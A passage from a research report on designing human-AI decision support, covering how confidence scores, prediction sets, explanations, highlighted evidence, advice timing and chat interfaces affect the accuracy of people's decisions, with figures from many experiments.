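| Biased towards the AI's original figure, with that figure recalibrated | 0.12 |

The violation is the largest drop in the chance of red from one situation to another where the AI's figure and the person's confidence were both at least as high. For the last group, the researchers recalibrated the AI's figure within four levels of confidence, using data from 302 of the participants.

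After a wrong first guess, people in the two best-aligned groups ended up choosing the pile's majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least aligned group. Recalibration raised the rate by only 2 points after a wrong first guess. It also raised the rate by 2 points after a right first guess, where the evidence was much stronger.

The 2-point gap is a better guide to what a designer could gain, because those two groups saw cards drawn in the same way and only the AI's figure differed. The 15-point gap likely arose because biasing the cards towards the AI's figure also made people's mistakes resemble the AI's. The AI therefore disagreed with wrong first guesses less often and had fewer chances to correct them. The theory doesn't explain the 15-point gap well, because the best strategy available to someone who reads the scores in the ordinary way would have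 been almost equally accurate in every group.

### Deliberately distorted scores

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might make them give it more. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded how people changed their answers after advice. They fitted one program to predict whether a person would move and another to predict how far. They then searched for the exaggeration that would most improve the simulated people's answers, using the rule

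log(odds shown) = α × log(model's odds) + β

"Odds" here means the odds that the recommended answer is right. When α (alpha) and β (beta) both equal 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and a confidence of 80% appears as 92%.

The exaggeration increased accuracy on four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on photographs of cities than with undistorted advice.

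The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and on all four tasks it was between 5 and 26 points more accurate than people working alone. Anything that made people follow it more often was therefore likely to help. On paintings, people given undistorted advice had reached about 76% in the first round of data collection, so a gain of 8.5 points would still leave them below the 90% that the advice alone scored. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method misleads users and write that it isn't currently suitable for practical use.

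Their participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) shows how quickly people can discover such exaggeration. Over 50 trials, 200 people used only the confidence score to judge whether an AI's answer was right, and received feedback each time.

| Confidence score | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
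|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when the AI was usually wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with undistorted ones. The reversed scale was the only one that many people (44%) had not learned. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula of the same form as the exaggeration rule, so a user could in principle undo a constant exaggeration completely. However, the conditions were ideal for learning, because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user would have been correct 97% of the time. A loan officer who waits two years to see whether a borrower repays would learn far more slowly.

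Telling users that an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low doesn't fix the problem. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In the first experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the scores were. In the second, they told new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

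| Average confidence shown | Noticed the distortion, not told | Noticed it, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew that the scores were too high followed fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were just as accurate as before.

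Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped in the earlier experiment but hurt in this one, probably because the AI's lead over people was much smaller here. People working alone scored 65% on these photographs, only five points below the AI, so they had little to gain from following it more often. When a model is far more accurate than its users, exaggerating its confidence could help for a while, but letting the model decide would usually help more, as earlier sections explained.

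### A distorted score as a teacher

A distorted score may be more useful in training. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested whether novices could learn from an AI to judge their own certainty. The 300 participants estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback on the right answer, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each judgement, and finally 180 with no help.

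All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's own calibration. The typical gap between the probabilities they gave and the actual frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, and didn't shrink in the other groups. The novices had started out very overconfident. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. A well-calibrated but very certain AI didn't give them cautious probabilities to copy.

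The participants learned to be less certain in general, but they didn't learn which cells were difficult. Their accuracy rose by about three points whichever display they had seen. The final test came in the same session, so their caution may have faded later. Better-calibrated users are still worth having, since the fact-checkers described earlier lost most of their potential gain because they were overconfident in their own evidence. A hospital could use cautious scores in training, explain that they are deliberately cautious, and show calibrated scores in the clinic.

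### Lists of possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, such as a choice among 20 diagnoses, a designer can show a prediction set instead of one answer with a score. The standard method, conformal prediction, builds the list in three steps:

1. Run the model on held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in its training. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so that a high score means the model did badly.
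2. Choose the coverage, which is how often the list should contain the right answer. Sort the scores and take as the cut-off the one in position (number of held-out cases + 1) × coverage, rounded up. With 99 held-out cases and 90% coverage, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and list all those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. For a patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the user sees the first two, and for a patient with one diagnosis at 95%, the user sees only that one. A longer list therefore means that the model is less certain.

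The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of old and new scores, and the list includes the right answer if the new case ranks in the first 90. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, though a poor model will produce long lists. But the 90% is an average over all patients. If one patient in five is unusual, the lists could contain the right answer for 97% of routine patients and only 62% of unusual ones.

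It is also less clear how to use a list of possible answers than how to use a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of such a list, called a prediction set, is not fully defined. For example, a doctor who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" doesn't know which is more likely, so she can't weigh the harm of missing one against the harm of missing the other.

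The lists seem to help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which 450 people identified objects in briefly shown pictures, emotions in online comments, or what kind of thing a name referred to. Some got no help, some got the model's top three answers, and some got conformal lists with about the same coverage. The conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Everyone could choose an answer that wasn't listed.

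On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with the model's top three answers or no help. The benefit was greatest when the list contained a single answer. On the object task, people with lists were also more accurate than the model, but so were people without help. On the other two tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than people with lists. On the emotion task, the model was right 67% of the time and people with lists were right 59% of the time.

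The lists in this trial didn't indicate which answer the model ranked first. The trial therefore shows that a list of varying length is better than one of fixed length, but it doesn't show that a list is better than the model's first choice with a calibrated score beside it.

### Restricting people to the list

A stricter design lets people choose only from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested both designs on 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the model 84.8%. At every competitive level of coverage, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could also pick "Other" and name a different category.

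Limiting people to the model's list of possible answers can help because people are poor at telling when the list omits the right one. If 90 lists in 100 contain the right answer, choosing an answer outside the list can be right only in the other 10 cases. Someone who does so 15 times will be wrong at least five times.

Designers have to choose the coverage carefully, because final accuracy under the strict design equals the coverage times how often people pick the right answer when the list contains it. The first three rows of this table are invented, and the last row shows how accurate people were without a list in the experiment.

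| Coverage | Right answer picked when listed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 88% | 83.6% |
| 100% (all answers listed) | 76% | 76.0% |

Raising the coverage makes the lists of possible answers longer and the choice harder. The best coverage depends on the people and the task, so a designer can find it only by trying several levels with real users.

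Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed up the search by assuming that someone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in any shorter list that still contains it. One response then gives information about many cut-offs. For example, someone who misses the right answer in a list of three would also have missed it in a list of five, and would have been wrong with any list that leaves it out. In tests with the collected answers, this method tried poor cut-offs less often than ordinary trial and error, and found a better cut-off than an earlier method that relied on a formula for how people choose. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same case for the first time with two different lists. But people were more accurate on average with shorter lists, except on the easiest images.

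The strict design has a serious drawback when the user knows something the model doesn't. A doctor who learns the right diagnosis from talking to the patient can't enter it if the list leaves it out. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to limit how often a list causes a mistake that the person wouldn't have made alone. They found that a stricter limit can lower average accuracy. A list that nobody can overrule also seems hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard the output. The evidence for restricting people to the list comes from online participants who sorted pictures and knew nothing about them that the model didn't.

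### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "almost certainly". It generates that statement as text, like the rest of its answer, and the stated confidence may not match how often such answers are right. Li and Steyvers describe current language models as particularly prone to overconfidence. In the quiz tournament described earlier, the stated confidence of agents built on 2025 models poorly predicted whether the agent or the team was right.

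A company can correct a model's stated confidence by recording how often its answers are right. If answers labeled "very likely" are right 70% of the time, the company can show users 70% instead. It would have to repeat this for each new version of the model. The correction helps only if answers with different stated confidence are right at different rates. If answers stated at 95% and at 70% are both right 65% of the time, the corrected score is 65% for both and gives the user no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

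Calibrated probabilities from a recent model can clearly separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in the fact-checking study imply that it was right on about 90% of the statements where it was confident and on fewer than 70% of the others.

Even a few confident errors can make people trust a model less and judge its answers less accurately. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right, over 60 questions with invented premises. After ten ordinary questions, some participants saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. Their bets afterwards averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw no such errors, and they judged the answers correctly 78% of the time instead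 of 89%. They also earned less per question (4.0 cents against 5.2), although the remaining 45 answers were as reliable as those the other group saw. Seeing five right answers with low confidence also reduced earnings, but only to 4.2 cents.

These results fit with the rapid learning in Li and Steyvers' experiment. People can correct for a score that is always too high, but no fixed correction works for a system that is usually reliable and occasionally very wrong.

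Less is known about the effect of particular words. Li and colleagues, who showed confidence as a percentage, list verbal confidence among the forms that still need testing. They suggest people judge software by the standards they apply to colleagues, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill. If so, a phrase like "I'm certain" could do more damage after a mistake than "98%". A designer could test this by giving two groups the same answers, one with percentages and the other with phrases matched to those percentages using past records.

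## Showing explanations and evidence

A confidence score estimates how likely a prediction is to be correct, but it gives the user nothing to check. Many systems therefore add an explanation, such as highlighted words in a document, a list of the facts that raised or lowered the prediction, or a paragraph of reasoning. An explanation can improve decisions by helping the user tell right advice from wrong, or by passing on information the user lacks, but it does neither if it only makes the advice more convincing.

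Making an explanation more persuasive can leave the score unchanged, as the earlier example of 100 cases shows. The person and the model disagree in 30 cases, and the model is right in 20 of them and the person in the other 10. Suppose that in these cases the person adopts 60% of the model's right answers and keeps 60% of their own, for an overall score of 78. A convincing explanation might lead them to adopt 70% of the model's right answers but keep only 40% of their own, and the score would still be 78. An explanation that raised both figures to 70% would lift the score to 81, one more than the model scores alone.

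Persuading people to follow the model raises the score when the model is much more accurate than they are, because they are then wrong in most disagreements. This probably explains why explanations helped in the early experiments described above, such as the one on fake hotel reviews.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues designed tests to remove that advantage. Crowdworkers either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as often as people. About 100 people took part in each condition, and they learned the right answer after every question.

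Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which supported either the AI's answer alone or its top two answers. An "adaptive" version supported the second answer only when the AI was unsure. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential phrases, chosen by either software or one of the researchers. For logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book.

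People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. The researcher's highlights did no better than the software's, so poor highlights don't seem to explain the lack of improvement. The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't improve.

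Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any prediction, and the same pattern has appeared with these explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 320 people, in which GPT-4o predicted people's incomes and students' results. Participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy didn't change significantly.

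*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between a plainer display of advice and a richer one. The richer display increased how often people followed correct advice from 68% to 77%, but reduced how often they rejected wrong advice from 44% to 35%. Because the advice was correct in three cases out of four, the share of appropriate responses rose from about 62% to 67%, still below the 75% that people would have reached by following all the advice.

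### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much effort to check as the task itself. People have little reason to check such explanations.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, where solving a case takes half a unit of effort. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting every answer yields 0.6 per case. Now suppose an explanation lets the person check each answer for an effort of *c* and then solve only the 20% of cases where the AI was wrong. This yields 1 − *c* − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9 − *c*, so checking is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.3. If solving a case took almost no effort, the person would solve it without needing the explanation.

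Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also drew its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Change | Effect on how often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Drawn path added, small maze (10 × 10) | No detectable change |
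| Drawn path added, medium maze (25 × 25) | No detectable change |
| Drawn path added, large maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Path written out as "left, up, right…" instead of drawn | Rose |
| Path coloured blue after crossing a wall | Fell to zero among 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent | Fell |

The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, but the other results fit their account. The drawn path also made people more accurate in large mazes. These experiments show that people will check advice when checking is easy and worth the effort. But every wrong answer in them came with a visibly impossible path. A real model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and then checking the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake.

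Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations produce complementarity only if they let the user verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer at a glance. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

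Verification can make even a very inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies images correctly 80% of the time and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise works alone, they will be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). An explanation can help the person check the AI's answer even if it doesn't describe how the model really reached that answer.

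Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. In the other 24, the team either didn't beat both or also beat both without the explanation. The match is close, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

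An explanation can also show that the AI's reasoning is wrong without showing that its answer is wrong. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but another path may lead to the same exit. A cancer model that highlights a mark outside the lung has given a bad reason, but the patient may still have cancer. Many of the decisions in this report can't be verified at all when someone has to make them. No explanation can show a judge that a defendant will return to court, or a loan officer that a borrower will repay. The explanation then has to help in some other way, such as by adding information.

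### Reasoning from language models

Users can verify a written solution to a mathematics problem only if they can follow it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who knew some science but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek R1, an early 2025 model.

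| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The full reasoning and the one-sided argument mostly made people accept more answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but this is too strong for the data. Each condition had only 25 people and about 200 judgements, so a rise from 54% to 60% could easily be chance, and the full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explaining two answers instead of one.

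The format of the reasoning may matter more. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary written reasoning with three interactive versions, and people checked the interactive ones faster and more accurately. This fits the maze result that people catch more mistakes when they can follow the steps easily. But an explanation doesn't always have an effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people the AI's prediction first and then an explanation. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 34% when the AI was wrong and fell only from 65% to 62% when the AI was right.

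### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to give people the material the model found and leave out its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Online raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

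The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues used the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 62%. On the 280 sentences left for people, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers next tested nine kinds of help for the raters, with about 70 people in each group. This table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for some of the displays.

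| Shown to raters | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Search results alone | No significant change | No significant change |
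| Two opposing arguments with evidence | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Raters who saw them were right 73.3% of the time overall, significantly more often than unaided raters. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but hurt enough when it was wrong to cancel the gain. One likely reason is that a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, so raters could reach their own conclusion from better evidence.

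In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw evidence was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their answers with the AI's raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the unaided raters from the first round. But people from earlier rounds could take part in the follow-up, so some raters had more practice, and the evidence may not explain all of the improvement.

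A third round suggests that practice mattered a great deal. By then, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Dividing the work between these raters and the AI gave 90.3%, almost as high as with evidence in the follow-up. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An organisation that tests a display on beginners should therefore test it again once they have experience.

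The benefit of evidence alone was also limited to cases where the AI was unsure. The AI's verdict is more useful on the other sentences, but the AI was accurate enough on those to decide without a person.

### Choosing a few facts to highlight

Evidence takes time to read, and a patient's file or a job application can contain hundreds of facts. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study software that reads the whole file, highlights a few facts and leaves the conclusion to the person. The person can check each fact and combine it with information the software doesn't have. However, the software's choice of facts also conveys information, which users may not know how to interpret.

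Suppose a house may need a new door for $1,000, a new roof for $9,000, or both. Each repair is needed half the time, independently of the other, and the screen has room to show the state of only one. One rule is to always show the roof. A cleverer rule is to show the door if exactly one repair is needed, and the roof otherwise. A buyer who knows the second rule is in use can always work out the state of both. For example, if the screen shows that the door is fine, the roof must need replacing. A buyer who doesn't know the rule learns only that the door is fine, and still puts the expected cost of the roof at $4,500.

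| Rule | Average squared error, buyer knows the rule | Average squared error, buyer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the roof | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show the door if exactly one repair is needed | 0 | 10.25 |

The errors are added up over both repairs, with costs in thousands of dollars. Guo and Spiess call someone who takes the selection rule into account "sophisticated" and someone who ignores it "naive". They prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and that finding the best rule for sophisticated users is computationally intractable in general, even if the screen shows only one fact. For naive users, software can try every small set of facts and keep the one that leads to the smallest error. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive users, because real people probably fall between the two types.

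For unrelated yes-or-no facts, the best rule for naive users is to show the most surprising ones. For example, a typical patient might have 100 test results, 20 of them abnormal, with each test abnormal in 20% of all patients. The doctor can see ten of the results and has to estimate the rest.

- If the screen always shows the same ten tests, the total squared error is 14.4.
- If it shows ten of the patient's abnormal results, the error falls to 9.6, even for a doctor who ignores how the software chose them.
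- If it shows the first ten abnormal results in a fixed order and the doctor knows this, the error falls to about 8.0. The doctor can infer that any test the software skipped was normal.

A simple rule like this is easy to explain to users, who then gain from knowing it but lose little if they forget.

When facts are related, showing more of them can mislead. Suppose a patient has disease A, disease B or neither, with equal probability. For a patient with neither, showing "not A" raises a naive doctor's estimate for disease B from one third to one half. The total squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.25, so showing nothing would be better. Showing both "not A" and "not B" would remove the error.

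Guo and Spiess also simulated naive buyers using data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the buyers' error by more than half, a large improvement over showing the same facts for every home. It even beat showing all 43 available facts. But the software chose the facts using each home's owner-reported market value, so it could pick ones that led the buyer towards a known answer. Software that had to predict the value would reduce the error less. The simulation also doesn't show how real buyers would respond.

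### Explaining what the model adds

A highlight is most useful if it concerns something the user has missed. Guo and colleagues built explanations on this principle for the house-price experiment described earlier, in which one model used two facts that participants couldn't interpret. A standard method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the facts the model used, showing, for example, that having no fireplace lowered the estimate by $13,300. This describes the model's calculation but doesn't distinguish what the user already knows from what the model adds.

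The new method, ILIV-SHAP, instead divides up the prediction's marginal value, which is what it adds to people's own judgements:

1. Estimate the marginal value of the model's prediction for this house.
2. Repeat this with predictions based on only some of the facts, using different combinations.
3. Credit each fact with its average contribution to that value.

Participants saw the ordinary SHAP table, with highlights on the facts that contributed most to this value. With the model that used all six facts, error fell by 6.9 points with the highlights, as mentioned earlier, compared with 5.9 points with the ordinary table alone and 6.0 with no explanation. The highlights therefore added about one point, while the ordinary table added nothing.

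The highlights didn't help with the other model, which used only the readable facts. The reduction was 5.3 points with highlights and 6.0 on average across all three displays. If the groups were about the same size, the reduction with the other two displays must have averaged about 6.3 points. Highlighting what a model adds may therefore do harm when the model adds little.

These results qualify Fok and Weld's argument. Participants couldn't verify a price from a fact with a meaningless name, but the highlight could still show them when the model had information they lacked. But the gain was measured against people's unaided guesses, so it shows augmentation, not complementarity. Guo and colleagues also created the information gap deliberately. A radiologist and a model examining the same X-ray have no such obvious gap, and a hospital would need many unaided readings to find out which parts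 of the image doctors tend to miss.

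## Choosing when advice appears and how the exchange runs

A designer can also choose when to show the prediction. Someone who sees it before studying the case may anchor on it, meaning their own estimate stays too close to it. Asking for the person's own answer first avoids this, but they then have to work through every case.

| When advice appears | Anchoring | Person's own effort | Extra time |
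|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Strongest | Person can accept the advice without studying the case | None |
| After the person answers | None on the first answer | A full judgement on every case | A second look at every case |
| After a delay | Weaker, if the person thinks while waiting | Depends on the person | The delay |
| On request | None until the person asks | Depends on the person | Little |
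| As a warning | None on the first answer | A full judgement on every case | A second look at a few cases |

Asking people to answer first creates a record of their unaided judgement, which many of the methods described earlier need, but it may also make them defend that answer. The radiologists in the knee-scan study answered first, then seldom switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong. Answering first also doesn't stop people from double-counting evidence that they and the AI share, because their first answer already includes it.

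Advice on request works well only if people know when they need it. The radiologists who assessed chest X-rays might have benefited, since predictions mostly hurt those who were already confident that a condition was absent, but the overconfident fact-checkers would probably have skipped advice they needed.

A warning system checks the person's draft decision and interrupts only if the model disagrees strongly enough, as a system in Kenyan clinics does. In the earlier example of 100 cases, suppose warnings appear in 15 of the 20 cases where only the model is right and in 3 of the 10 where only the person is right. Someone who accepts every warning gets 82 cases right, two more than the model alone, and reconsiders only 18. But no warning appears in the 10 cases where both are wrong, and the lack of a warning may make the person more certain of those answers.

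### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these arrangements as "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick judgements and push people to reason. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

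Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The analysis covered 199 online participants, most of whom tried two designs. The performance figures measure whether participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

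| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. Buçinca and colleagues call every such case over-reliance, whether or not the person would have been right alone. People without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong.

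Overall accuracy rose by only one point, however. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have added almost five points overall. Accuracy on the other meals must therefore have fallen, from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people reject good advice as well as bad. Both groups did worse than the AI alone. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show which timing is best.

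Users liked the forcing designs only slightly less. They rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and gave them lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though chance could explain the last two differences. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a bigger concern for designers who rely on satisfaction surveys.

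Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained by similar amounts on the ingredient alone.

### Choosing what to make people think about

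A prompt can give people something specific to think about, which a delay alone doesn't do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared prompts of this kind. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task the AI had produced a plan and then a draft that followed it, and the researchers had planted a mistake in three of the five plans. One group was prompted to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third to do both. A fourth group got no prompt.

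People missed the planted mistakes least often with the "assumptions" prompt and most often with the "what if" prompt (chi-squared = 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). With groups of 45 and 50 people, that statistic implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless almost everyone or almost nobody missed the mistakes. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. The test treats each person's three answers as independent, which makes the gap look more certain than it is.

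A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. Adjustment should rarely reverse the result of a randomised experiment. The analysis also estimated higher accuracy on the plans with mistakes, where raw accuracy was lower. One possible explanation is that it modelled wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case it would support the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for any particular prompt.

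Participants rated the two prompts combined as the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. This is another reason not to choose a design by asking users which one helped.

### What gets lost in conversation

A conversation lets people ask for advice when they want it and give the model their private information, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat assistant or a dashboard of charts for the same manufacturing data. Chat felt less demanding and was faster on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate.

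The clearest evidence of how conversation can fail comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios describing symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. Participants named possibly relevant conditions and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They used one of three language models from 2024 or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

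| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during conversations with people | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| People's final answers | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

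The first drop in the table, about 26 points on average, happened mainly because information didn't reach the model or the model misread it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

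The second drop was larger, at 34 points or more on average, and came after the model had already named a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which favoured longer lists because it required only one match, while people named only 1.33 conditions on average.

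The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A person with no medical training has little chance of noticing such a mistake.

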